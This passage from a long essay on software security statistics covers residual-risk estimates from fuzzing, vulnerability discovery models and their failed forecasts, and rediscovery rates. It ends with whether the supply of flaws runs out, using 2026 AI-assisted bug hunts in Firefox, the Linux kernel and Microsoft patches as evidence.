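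| G, H, I, J and K | 1 each |
| Total | 1,000 |

Five flaws have appeared exactly once in the 1,000 reports, so the estimated chance that the next report will concern a new flaw is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This is reasonable because if we removed one report at random and treated it as the next to arrive, its flaw would look new in only five cases out of 1,000. In the other 995, the same flaw would already be in the remaining reports.

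If the vendor fixes all 11 flaws, the testers should have about 5 failures a month instead of 1,000. But if 100 million people then use the program as the testers did, they would have about 50,000 failures a month, all from flaws that nobody has seen before. The estimate doesn't show whether those failures would come from one flaw or from thousands.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to fuzzing by treating it like a biologist's search for new species. Each generated input is a sample, and the species are things the program may do in response, such as running a particular piece of code. Even a fuzzer that has found no vulnerabilities will have reached some pieces of code only once, so the formula can estimate its chance of reaching new code. Applied to vulnerabilities alone, the formula would give a residual risk of zero, because no vulnerability would have appeared exactly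 once. The chance of reaching new code is an upper limit on the residual risk because, as long as a bug counts as new behaviour, reaching new code is at least as likely as finding a new bug.

That limit can be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one piece of code in a program often leads to many others, so the pieces can't be treated like independent species. In their example, the first input reaches 23 pieces of code, so the formula gives 23/1, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of the program and reaches about 1,000 new pieces, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to more than 10.

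Lee and Böhme instead counted the inputs that reached some code that no other input reached. In the example, three of the first 100 inputs did so, which gives a more sensible estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the older method's. A tester who waited for the older estimate to fall below a chosen level would waste about seven times as much time as one who used the newer estimate.

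### Testers and users try different things

Böhme's estimate concerns the next input from a fuzzer, which may have little to do with what a user does next. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applied the same s/n formula to reports from people testing a program before its release. Here, a flaw's frequency depends on how many users run into it, so ten flaws in an obscure settings menu may count for less than one on the sign-in screen.

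They call s/n an upper bound, but it exceeds the true value only on average. In one simulation, they gave a program 20 equally common flaws and drew 25 encounters with them at random. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89%.

Every observation in the simulation is an encounter with some flaw, so s/n estimates the share of encounters that will involve a new one, whereas most users of a real program may encounter no flaws. In the example with 10,000 testers, 0.5% of failures would come from new flaws, but these would affect only about 0.05% of users in a month.

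The method needs records of how many people encountered each flaw, such as automatic crash reports. A public list of bugs lacks this information, because people usually report a known bug only once. If every bug appears on the list exactly once, s/n is 100%, however thoroughly people have tested the program. For this reason, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on simulated data. The estimate applies only to the current version of the program. Fixing a crash may let users reach code that the crash had blocked, and the vendor would then need new reports.

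A system's **operational profile** is the distribution of inputs and conditions in its real use. A fault's failure rate depends on this profile, so each rate in this section applies to a particular group of people or machines using the program in a particular way. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated how much a change of profile can matter. One of his examples is a small program that starts with ten lines of code and then takes one of two branches, each also ten lines long. If testers send 99% of their runs down the first branch and users send half of theirs down each, the second branch runs 50 times as often in use as it did in testing. Averaged over the three parts of the program, the limit on the failure rate becomes

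(1 + 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01)/3 ≈ 17

times what it was under the test profile.

If the testers had split their runs evenly, the limit would have stayed the same however the users divided theirs. A lower limit in one branch would have balanced a higher one in the other. Bishop called this a fair test. Testers can rarely construct one for a whole program, because real programs contain loops, shared code and decisions that depend on each other. Testing parts separately can get closer to it.

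Bishop also plotted field data from a commercial telephone switch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use. He suggested that this may have happened when the switch went from trials to full operation. Brady and his colleagues reported something similar. In their experience of software development, a team of testers quickly improves a program and then finds little more, but another tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly.

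These differences affect the second half of premise 3, that the search after release is larger and more varied. It isn't always larger in number of inputs. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second gets through 86 million in a day, nearly as many as 100 million people who each try one. Users add variety because they have different computers, files, habits and goals. A fuzzer may try billions of similar inputs and never produce a combination that thousands of customers use every day.

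### Each new flaw costs more than the last

A vendor could try to make up for its smaller number of users by running far more tests. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this with two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of computing time. They found that with twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time, but that finding each additional new flaw in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

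The first conclusion follows almost directly from the study's method. The study timed each discovery on a single machine and, instead of running the fuzzers on hundreds of machines, divided those times by the number of machines, assuming that they would share their results perfectly. On this basis, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find vulnerabilities that took one machine an average of 5 hours and 40 minutes. Real machines would lose some time coordinating their work.

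In one set of tests, researchers fuzzed 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, for eight minutes. Each doubling of the number of machines, from 1 to 32, added roughly the same number of discoveries. A straight line fitted this pattern with an R² of 97%, where 100% would be a perfect fit. If a vendor must double its machines to find each additional flaw, it needs about 1,000 times as many to find ten more.

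We would expect this if flaws vary in rarity over many orders of magnitude, as in Brady and his colleagues' explanation of Adams's data. Each doubling of effort reaches flaws about half as frequent as the last ones, so if each level of rarity has equally many flaws, each doubling finds the same number.

The pattern is not exact. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed the LibXML2 library for three months, coverage suddenly increased after a period of slow progress, presumably because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) also provides evidence that fuzzers find bugs more slowly over time but don't stop finding them. It reports that fuzzing found a bug in 36% of projects in Google's OSS-Fuzz programme in their first session and in 20% in their second, and that fuzzers were still finding new bugs after thousands of sessions.

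Vendors struggle to find before release what users will find afterwards, because the running time needed grows exponentially with the number of faults found. In the earlier example, testers ran the program for a million hours, and 100 million users then ran it for 36.5 billion hours in their first year. To match that, the vendor would have to keep more than four million machines running for a year. If every tenfold increase in running time reveals another 100 faults, the users would reveal about 460 that the testers missed. The vendor doesn't have to pay for this use, but the failures cause harm.

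An attacker who relies on the vendor's methods faces the same costs. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Fixing the flaws its own fuzzer can find therefore gives a vendor real protection against attackers with the same fuzzer and a similar budget.

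### Attackers who search on purpose

The formulas for failure rates treat each hour of use as an independent draw from a fixed operational profile. That may fairly describe many people going about their work. But attackers choose inputs to cause a failure, and they use what they learn from one attempt to choose the next.

Ordinary software always put the correct number in the length field of a heartbeat message, so the Heartbleed fault caused no leaks in normal use. Servers could have answered a trillion correct messages without exposing the fault, and by the rule of three, the estimated chance of a leak per message would have been less than three in a trillion. But an attacker who knew that servers didn't check the length could cause a leak with every message.

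Bishop's method for adjusting to a new profile would not have helped either. It assumes that a fault causes more failures only when the faulty code runs more often. He acknowledged that this is open to challenge, because the values that reach the code can change while the number of runs stays the same. An attacker changes those values by misstating the payload length in a heartbeat request, and the server runs the same lines of code as it would for a correct request.

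An attacker may also find a rare fault by reading the code instead of trying many inputs. If a program fails only when a 32-bit number has one particular value, a random input has about a one in four billion chance of triggering the failure, but someone who reads the code may spot the value in a minute. The vendor's staff can read the code too, so they may find the fault before release. Whether they do depends on which methods they use and how well those methods suit the fault.

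Even automated tools depart from the simple model. Many modern fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and produce variations on them, so their profile changes as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains why nobody can estimate the residual risk of these fuzzers directly, and identifies systematic errors in the estimators designed for simpler ones.

A test can also be less informative if its trials are not independent. If 10,000 inputs are slight variations on 100 originals, and all the variations on an original pass or fail together, the testers have made only 100 independent observations. The rule of three then supports a failure probability below 3%, instead of 0.03%. Thousands of hours of testing by people with the same training and tools may have the same weakness.

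The effort needed to find new flaws also grows exponentially only while the search method stays the same. A new method may easily find a flaw that an old one would almost never reach, as USBFuzz did in the Linux kernel. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) mathematically models a scenario in which a simple fuzzer stops finding vulnerabilities within a few months, while more "creative" searchers are still finding them ten years later. Adding computing power is worthwhile only while the searcher can still find new kinds of flaws.

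For accidental failures, then, premise 3 is supported by a well-understood mechanism and by numbers. But statistics from ordinary use do not set an upper limit on what a deliberate attacker can achieve. For deliberate attacks, the premise depends mostly on the variety of methods people try. Someone outside the company may try a method that the vendor did not, and that method may make it easy to find a flaw that was extremely rare in the vendor's tests.

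## Models that forecast how many vulnerabilities will be found

A **vulnerability discovery model** is a formula for the total number of vulnerabilities people will have found in a product by time t, usually measured in months since release. It differs from a reliability model, which forecasts how often a program will fail. A discovery model counts a vulnerability once, even if attackers use it in a million break-ins. It also counts a vulnerability that a researcher finds by reading the code, even if the program never fails because of it. If these models worked well, a vendor could estimate at release how many vulnerabilities people would find later, and when, and plan its work accordingly.

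### The main formulas

*Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (Alhazmi and Malaiya, 2005) compares five models. In the table, y is the total number of vulnerabilities found by time t, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data.

| Model | Total found by time t | Rate of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's thermodynamic model | y = a ln(t) + c | Falls in proportion to 1/t |
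| Rescorla's linear trend | y = at²/2 + bt | Rises or falls by the same amount each month |
| Rescorla's exponential trend | y = N(1 − e^(−λt)) | Falls by the same percentage each month |
| Logarithmic Poisson model | y = a ln(1 + bt) | Falls by the same percentage with each discovery |
| Alhazmi–Malaiya logistic model | y = B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1) | Rises, then falls |

*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) applied to security the law that failure rates fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. If vulnerabilities are found at this rate, the total found grows with the logarithm of time, so it keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Anderson assumed that testers try inputs at random, remove every bug they find and introduce no new ones. The logarithmic Poisson model, which Musa and Okumoto developed for ordinary software faults, gives almost the same curve but starts from zero.

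Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested whether discoveries slow down as a product ages by fitting a linear and an exponential trend to data from four operating systems. The linear trend describes a rate that changes steadily, without assuming a mechanism. The exponential trend follows if a program contains a fixed number of vulnerabilities and people are equally likely to find any of the remaining ones in a given month. Rescorla found no significant trend in any of the four systems, and the data for Windows NT 4.0 were so irregular that the exponential fit gave no result.

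Alhazmi and Malaiya point out that all of these models except their own assume a steady effort to find vulnerabilities. In practice, people pay more attention to an operating system as it gains users, and less once a newer version replaces it.

### The logistic curve for Windows 98

Alhazmi and Malaiya's formula is the solution of the equation

dy/dt = Ay(B − y),

where dy/dt is the number of discoveries per month. The factor B − y is the number still to be found, so discoveries slow down as it shrinks. The factor y represents growing attention, which the equation treats as proportional to the number of vulnerabilities already found.

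Malaiya, in *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives a fit to Windows 98 data from 1999 to 2002, with A = 0.004873, B = 37.73 and C = 0.5543. B is the total that people will eventually find, about 38 vulnerabilities. A determines the pace together with B. Their product is 0.184, which means that the total at first doubles a little faster than every four months. C determines the starting point. At t = 0 the formula gives

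37.73/(37.73 × 0.5543 + 1) ≈ 1.7

vulnerabilities, and a larger C would have meant a lower start and a later rise. Discoveries come fastest when people have found half the total, which happens after 16.5 months. The rate is then AB²/4, or about 1.7 per month.

The table compares this curve with an invented one that has twice the ceiling but the same starting point and value of AB.

| Months | Published fit (B = 37.7) | Ceiling doubled (B = 75.5) |
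|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| 24 | 30.1 | 49.7 |
| 36 | 36.7 | 71.4 |

After six months the curves differ by a fifth of a vulnerability, so nobody could tell from the data which one a piece of software was following. While y is small, the equation is approximately dy/dt = ABy, so a forecaster can estimate AB from early data but cannot estimate the ceiling, B, until discoveries have begun to slow down.

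Even then, the estimate can be badly wrong. The Windows 98 curve matched its data almost perfectly. Its chi-squared statistic, which measures the gaps between predicted and observed totals, was 7.4, and anything below 60.5 would have passed. (The test is lenient here because each month's total includes all earlier discoveries and so cannot fluctuate much.) But a later table in Malaiya's slides lists 84 known vulnerabilities in Windows 98, more than twice the estimated ceiling.

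Malaiya suggests that departures from the model come from code shared by several versions of Windows. People who examine a newer version may find vulnerabilities that the older one also contains. The fitted curve had levelled off, but a curve can level off either because people lose interest in a product or because few vulnerabilities remain. B is therefore at best an estimate of how many vulnerabilities people will find if attention keeps following the same pattern, rather than of how many exist.

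The forecasts for Windows XP were further off. In early 2005 it had 88 known vulnerabilities, and both the exponential and the logistic formula passed Alhazmi and Malaiya's test. The data formed nearly a straight line, and part of either curve can look like one. But the exponential formula forecast an eventual total of about 5,629, and the logistic formula forecast 107.5. Colorado State University (2006) reported that the count had reached 173 by June 2006 and presented this as a success because the logistic model had correctly predicted rapid growth. However, the count was already 60% above the total that model had forecast. Malaiya's later table lists 728 vulnerabilities.

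### An independent test on browsers

The people who proposed these models had usually tested them by fitting a curve to all the data then available. In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) instead tested how well each model would have performed at different points in a product's life. They used 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari, and counted each release's vulnerabilities in up to five ways. This gave them 4,063 samples, each running from a browser's release to some month at least half a year later.

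They fitted eight models to every sample: the five above, a straight line and two other S-shaped curves. A model got full credit for a good fit, half credit for an inconclusive one and none for a failure. They rejected models that scored below one half. To test forecasts, they fitted each curve to the data up to a given month and compared its predictions with the number of vulnerabilities found over the next 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

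Anderson's model and Rescorla's linear trend failed at every age. The straight line, y = at + b, did best in a browser's first year, and the logistic model did best from the 13th month to the 36th. The published version of the study, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), recommends the straight line for the first 6 to 12 months. This would make sense if early data cannot be used to predict where a curve will bend, since adding a ceiling to the model would then add another source of error.

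None of the better models could forecast 24 months ahead or fit the data well once a browser was more than about four years old. For browsers in their first year, even the straight line's 12-month forecasts were not significantly better than the cut-off for rejection. Results also varied between versions of the same browser. After 30 months, the logistic curve fitted Firefox 3.0 well, gave an inconclusive result for Firefox 2.0 and failed for Firefox 1.0.

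Nguyen and Massacci took the failure of Anderson's model as evidence that security and reliability follow different laws. That conclusion seems too strong, because Anderson's t is the amount of testing and theirs is months since release. The 1/t law could hold for testing time even if it fails for calendar time. For example, if total testing doubled every three months, its logarithm would rise at a constant rate, so Anderson's formula would produce a straight line when plotted against calendar time, the shape that fitted young browsers best.

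### Measuring effort instead of months

The amount of searching for vulnerabilities in a month can change greatly during a product's life. Malaiya gives 147 million internet users at the end of 1998 and 451 million two years later, so a product that kept the same share of users would have had about three times as much use per month by then.

The number of vulnerabilities recorded also varies by month. Malaiya tallied 444 vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer from 1997 to 2007, and 93 of them were dated December, compared with an average of 37 per calendar month. Some of the December excess may come from record-keeping. Rescorla noticed that a database had many entries dated 31 December 1999 and suspected an end-of-year clean-up.

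Alhazmi and Malaiya therefore also proposed an **effort-based model**, which replaces time with use. They multiplied the number of internet users by the product's market share and added up the results month by month. If E is this total in millions of user-months, the formula is

y = B(1 − e^(−λE)).

For Windows 98, the fit gave B = 37 and λ = 0.000505. At that rate, people would find half of the 37 vulnerabilities after about 1,370 million user-months, such as 100 million users for nearly 14 months or 200 million for nearly seven. The curve fitted the data closely, but its ceiling was as far below the later count of 84 as the logistic model's was.

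The amount a program is used is also an imperfect measure of how much people search it for vulnerabilities, because ordinary use may never trigger a vulnerability such as Heartbleed. More users may attract more researchers, but ten million new users do not add a fixed number of hours of expert work.

Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, measured search effort more directly. They attacked Juice Shop, an imitation online store with deliberate security flaws, in eight sessions of about five hours each. They found 43 vulnerabilities and recorded the time they spent on each of two testing tools and on manual inspection. A model that used these three times predicted later discoveries better than the logistic model did.

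The result shows the value of knowing which methods people use, but the way the researchers recorded time probably made it look stronger. For manual inspection, they timed how long it took to retrace the steps to a vulnerability they had already found. One five-hour session produced three discoveries but only 51 seconds of recorded effort. Hours of fruitless searching hardly appear in the data, so recorded effort would tend to rise and fall with the number of discoveries. A vendor making a real forecast would also have to predict how much time outsiders will spend on each method.

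New methods are even harder to allow for. After 36 months, the logistic curve for Windows 98 implies that about one vulnerability remains to be found and that discoveries come about once every five and a half months. If someone then built a fuzzer that reached code nobody had tested, it might find ten in a week. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier data, because A and B reflect what people found with the methods they had. Malaiya lists better tools, including fuzzers, among the likely causes of higher discovery rates. A forecaster can refit the curve after such a jump, but the original forecast will already have been wrong.

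### The honeymoon effect

Most of the models in the first table predict that discoveries will be fastest at release, when a program has the most flaws and nobody has removed the easy-to-find ones. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, using 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. They compared the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first wait would be longer than the second in about half of the releases if discoveries came at a constant rate, and in fewer than half if the easy vulnerabilities came first.

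In 431 releases, or 62%, the wait from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. Clark and colleagues call this the **honeymoon effect**. The median release went 110 days before its first vulnerability was found. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and for major releases it was 1.8.

They argue that attackers need time to become familiar with a program. Someone who has found one vulnerability may know where to look for similar ones or may have built tools that make the next search easier, and news of the discovery may draw in other people. The first vulnerability found in a release also affected earlier versions 77% of the time. These vulnerabilities had gone undiscovered for the whole life of at least one previous release, so they were probably not easy to find. The wait for the first vulnerability also tended to be shorter,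 relative to the wait for the second, when the first was in old code that attackers had already had time to study.

The effect is moderate, and familiarity may not explain all of it. Researchers often report vulnerabilities in batches, and a second report that arrives with the first makes the wait for the first look long by comparison. Some new releases also contain vulnerabilities that are already public. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which means the typical release had no honeymoon.

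The finding still matters when fitting a curve to early data. If few vulnerabilities are found in the first months after release, the program may have few of them, or attackers may still be learning how it works. The logistic model allows for a slow start, but Clark and colleagues found that its three phases of slow, steady and declining discovery did not describe their data accurately.

### What a forecaster would need

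Anyone fitting such a curve to a new product would have to decide what counts as one vulnerability. Nguyen and Massacci cite a memory flaw in Firefox 13 that had one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the National Vulnerability Database. They would also have to decide what counts as one product. Successive versions of Firefox could differ in 30% or more of their code, and when Nguyen and Massacci combined versions 1.0 and 1.5, the total followed a trend that neither version showed separately. If a vendor keeps adding code, new vulnerabilities replace those that people find, and the curve may never level off. Malaiya's slides show about 45 discoveries a year across four Windows releases from 1998 to 2009, with little sign of leveling off.

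The forecaster would then need either enough data to see discoveries slowing down or a separate estimate of the ceiling. Alhazmi and Malaiya suggest estimating the ceiling by multiplying the size of the program by the number of vulnerabilities per line in similar products. Windows 95 had 0.0033 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines. Applying that rate to the 40 million lines of Windows XP gives 132 vulnerabilities, less than a fifth of the 728 in Malaiya's later table. Both products are versions of Windows, so an estimate for a product with no closely related products could be much worse.

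Finally, the forecaster would need to know how much effort people will put into searching, which methods they will use, and whether a better method is likely to appear. Vendors may know this about their own staff but can only guess about everyone else. Without that knowledge, the browser results justify little more than collecting about six months of data and extending a straight line a few months beyond it.

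## Whether the supply of vulnerabilities runs out

The forecasts failed partly because nobody knew how many vulnerabilities were left to find. A rougher question is whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Security researchers call them **sparse** if there are few enough that finding and fixing them makes much difference, and **dense** if so many remain that fixing the known ones barely affects what attackers can find. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* credits the security researcher Dan Geer with posing the question this way in 2014.

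Suppose a program has 6 vulnerabilities, all equally easy to find, and an attacker secretly knows one of them. If the vendor finds and fixes one, there is a one in six chance that it is the attacker's. An attacker who has not found any yet will need 20% longer, on average, to find one, because five remain instead of six. A vendor that fixes one a week will finish in six weeks. If the program has 6,000 vulnerabilities, the chance of fixing the attacker's is one in 6,000, an attacker still looking for one needs only 0.02% longer, and the vendor will finish in 115 years.

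Some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others, and whether the supply runs out may depend on the software. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer's view that vulnerabilities are scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them. It also quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who thinks they are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so fixing the ones that are easy to find still helps a great deal. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that vulnerabilities are sparse in any single project that researchers study intensively, such as OpenSSL or Chrome. But there is an enormous amount of other code, and programmers keep changing it.

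### Two studies of whether discoveries slow down

If fixing vulnerabilities depletes the supply, people should find fewer as time passes. Rescorla found no significant trend in four operating systems. He also tested the idea by grouping vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, using programs with at least 20 entries in ICAT, the US government index that later became the National Vulnerability Database. He dated each vulnerability by the release of the earliest version it affected, which left 1,391 usable cases. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

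He then fitted curves to all the vulnerabilities together. He knew this would exaggerate depletion, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old vulnerabilities to find. Even so, he estimated that people took about 2.5 years to find half of the vulnerabilities. Severe ones seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest.

Rescorla concluded that disclosing vulnerabilities might do more harm than good. When a researcher discloses one, attackers use it against people who have not installed the patch. Call the cost of these attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same vulnerability, in which case there is also a period of secret attacks, which cost C_priv. If p is the probability that an attacker finds it, disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

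p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the public attacks would cost 100 and the secret ones 25, disclosure reduces the expected cost only if p, the chance that someone else would find the same vulnerability, is above 80%. When vulnerabilities are plentiful, p is close to zero, so disclosure would nearly always do harm. Faster patching weakens this argument by lowering C_pub, the cost of the public attacks.

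Rescorla's data were consistent with a constant rate of discovery but did not establish one. The best-fitting line for Red Hat Linux 7.0 fell by about 0.6 discoveries per quarter, when the average was fewer than five per quarter. That would be a steep decline, but the data were too few and too irregular to distinguish it from no decline. The dates were also unreliable, because ICAT often omitted older versions that a vulnerability affected. Rescorla expected this error to exaggerate depletion, but it could also have hidden a trend by putting vulnerabilities in the wrong yearly group.

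In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter responded with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They reasoned that if vulnerabilities were not running out there, they were probably not running out in less careful projects either. They traced each vulnerability through the project's record of code changes and concentrated on those already present in version 2.3, from May 1998. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, did not overlap.

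The old code mattered because most of it was still in use. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since 1998, and 62% of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during the study dated from 1998 or earlier.

The main objection is that Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking. If researchers had spent half as much time on the old code in the later years, reports could have halved without any depletion. The number of people involved can change, as *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found at Mozilla, where the number of people committing vulnerability fixes varied in proportion to the number of fixes. Ozment and Schechter also counted closely related reports as one vulnerability, and warned that this might make depletion look faster than it was.

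Their estimate that people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities is less convincing than the decline itself. It comes from Musa's logarithmic model, the only one of the seven they tried that fitted the data and predicted it acceptably. In that model the total found rises without limit, so it is unclear what total the 67.6% refers to. Ozment's earlier estimate, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, was too optimistic. He later added a note to the paper reporting that, with more data, OpenBSD's depletion began later and went more slowly than he had first estimated.

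The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Reports fell from 58 to 28 between successive periods of 3.75 years, so the rate halved about every 3.6 years. Rescorla got a faster decline, with the rate halving every 2.5 years, from the curves that he thought exaggerated depletion. For two of his four systems, he had only a few dozen vulnerabilities over three years, and a decline as slow as 3.6 years per halving would be hard to see in so little data.

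Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs were becoming more secure, although new code was not reliably safer than old code. Part of their evidence was a fall in residual vulnerabilities, meaning those present in the code on a given date but found later. This count has to approach zero at the end of the data, because it leaves out anything found after that point. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that the true figures for recent releases might be higher, and events in 2026 showed that Firefox's were much higher.

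### What it means when two people find the same flaw

**Rediscovery**, when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability, offers another way to estimate the supply. Suppose one team finds 50 vulnerabilities in a program, a second team finds 40, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's vulnerabilities. If all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find, the second team's 40 are probably about a fifth of the total, so the program has about 200. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. For lists of the same length, a smaller overlap suggests a larger supply.

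Ablon and Bogart measured how often outsiders independently found and disclosed the vulnerabilities that BUSBY, the exploit-writing group in the RAND study, was keeping secret. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found and disclosed 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from vendors' records. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. Of 2,679 vulnerabilities, most of them high-severity or critical, 340 (12.7%) had been rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL it was only 3.5%, but that was two cases out of 57. An earlier version of the study gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included duplicates that Google's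 automated testing system had generated by itself.

The two studies measured different things. RAND's figure is the chance that a secretly held vulnerability becomes public, so it leaves out cases in which a second group found the same vulnerability and also kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted reports to a vendor, and the people reporting may have been using the same tools on the same code at the same time. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

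The vendors' records probably miss many rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a vulnerability once a patch is available, so the count effectively stops then, and some projects do not record duplicates. Neel Mehta and the company Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta. People may also rediscover less serious vulnerabilities more often. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe bugs and 28.1% of those in the next most severe category.

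Neither estimate shows whether the whole supply is sparse, because some vulnerabilities are much easier to find than others. If a program has 6,000 vulnerabilities but a popular fuzzer can reach only 60, two teams using that fuzzer might find 30 each, with 15 in common. The overlap would suggest a total of 60, leaving out the other 5,940. Rescorla thought it likely that people rediscover a few obvious vulnerabilities while a large remainder stays almost untouched. A high rediscovery rate is therefore evidence that the vulnerabilities common methods can find are sparse, but other methods may find many more.

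### New search methods in 2026

In 2026 AI models became much better at finding vulnerabilities, and several groups used them on software that people had already searched for years. This was a rough test of whether the supply runs out, since the models should have found little if few vulnerabilities were left.

The first search of Firefox used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that over two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, sent Mozilla 112 reports and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Most of the fixes went into Firefox 148. Mozilla then used an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that this search led to fixes for 271 more vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, about 12 times as many as the first search found.

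Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month*. Even without the 271 found with Mythos, the total would have been about seven times that average. Of the 271, 180 were high-severity, meaning an attacker could exploit them if a user simply visited a malicious page. One of the flaws was 20 years old, so it was in every Firefox release that Shi and colleagues studied, but their count of residual vulnerabilities could not include it.

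More than the model changed between the two searches, so they were not a controlled experiment. Mozilla's engineers gave much of the credit to the software that directed the model and made it produce a working test case for each suspected flaw. Davi Ottenheimer, the president of a security consultancy, used two cheaper Anthropic models with his own software. He reported that they found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents, and that two of the eight matched ones Mythos had found. He criticised Mozilla for not showing what Mythos could find that cheaper models or existing tools could not. These objections matter for judging Mythos, but they don't make the supply of vulnerabilities look any smaller. If cheap models can also find vulnerabilities in Firefox, more people can search for them.

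Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that it would soon be possible to find them all. Its main reasons were that Mythos could find every type of vulnerability that human experts could, and that it had found none that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla added that Firefox has a modular design so that people can reason about whether it is correct, which makes flaws beyond human understanding unlikely.

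These reasons concern the kinds of flaws Firefox contains, not how many there are. Any program of finite length has a finite number of faults, but that number could be 300 or 30,000. An expert might be able to find any one of 30,000 flaws but have time to find only a few dozen. To show that the supply is nearly exhausted, Mozilla would need to run another equally thorough search and find far fewer flaws.

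Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Empirical Security took the thousands of flaws that AI models had found in heavily audited software as confirmation that vulnerabilities are dense. A large first batch of discoveries is consistent with either view, because 271 could be most of the vulnerabilities in Firefox or a small part of them.

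The results for the Linux kernel show more clearly how much the number of vulnerabilities found depends on the search method. The security news site WeLiveSecurity describes an August 2026 conference talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili, a professor at Arizona State University. He and his students found about 300 vulnerabilities in the kernel with older GPT models. They then organised the search into workflows like those used with Mythos, ran three GPT models, and found about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, the figure reached about 1,000. They were finding flaws faster than they could write them up and propose fixes, so the kernel's developers had probably not confirmed all of them.

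Anthropic's Mythos had reportedly found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. The overlap between that list and Arizona State's 1,000 could be used to estimate the total by the mark and recapture method. If 400 vulnerabilities were on both lists, the estimate would be about 1,200, and the two searches would have found most of them. If only 48 were on both, the estimate would be about 10,000. Both estimates would probably be too low, since language models with similar training may find the same flaws easy to detect.

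Microsoft's monthly figures up to July 2026 do not show discoveries slowing. WeLiveSecurity counted 169 CVEs in the company's patches in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of the June CVEs were Microsoft's own, and CVE totals depend heavily on how people report and group flaws. But together with the Arizona State results, these counts suggest the supply was still far from exhausted in mid-2026.

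### Whether newly found flaws are getting younger

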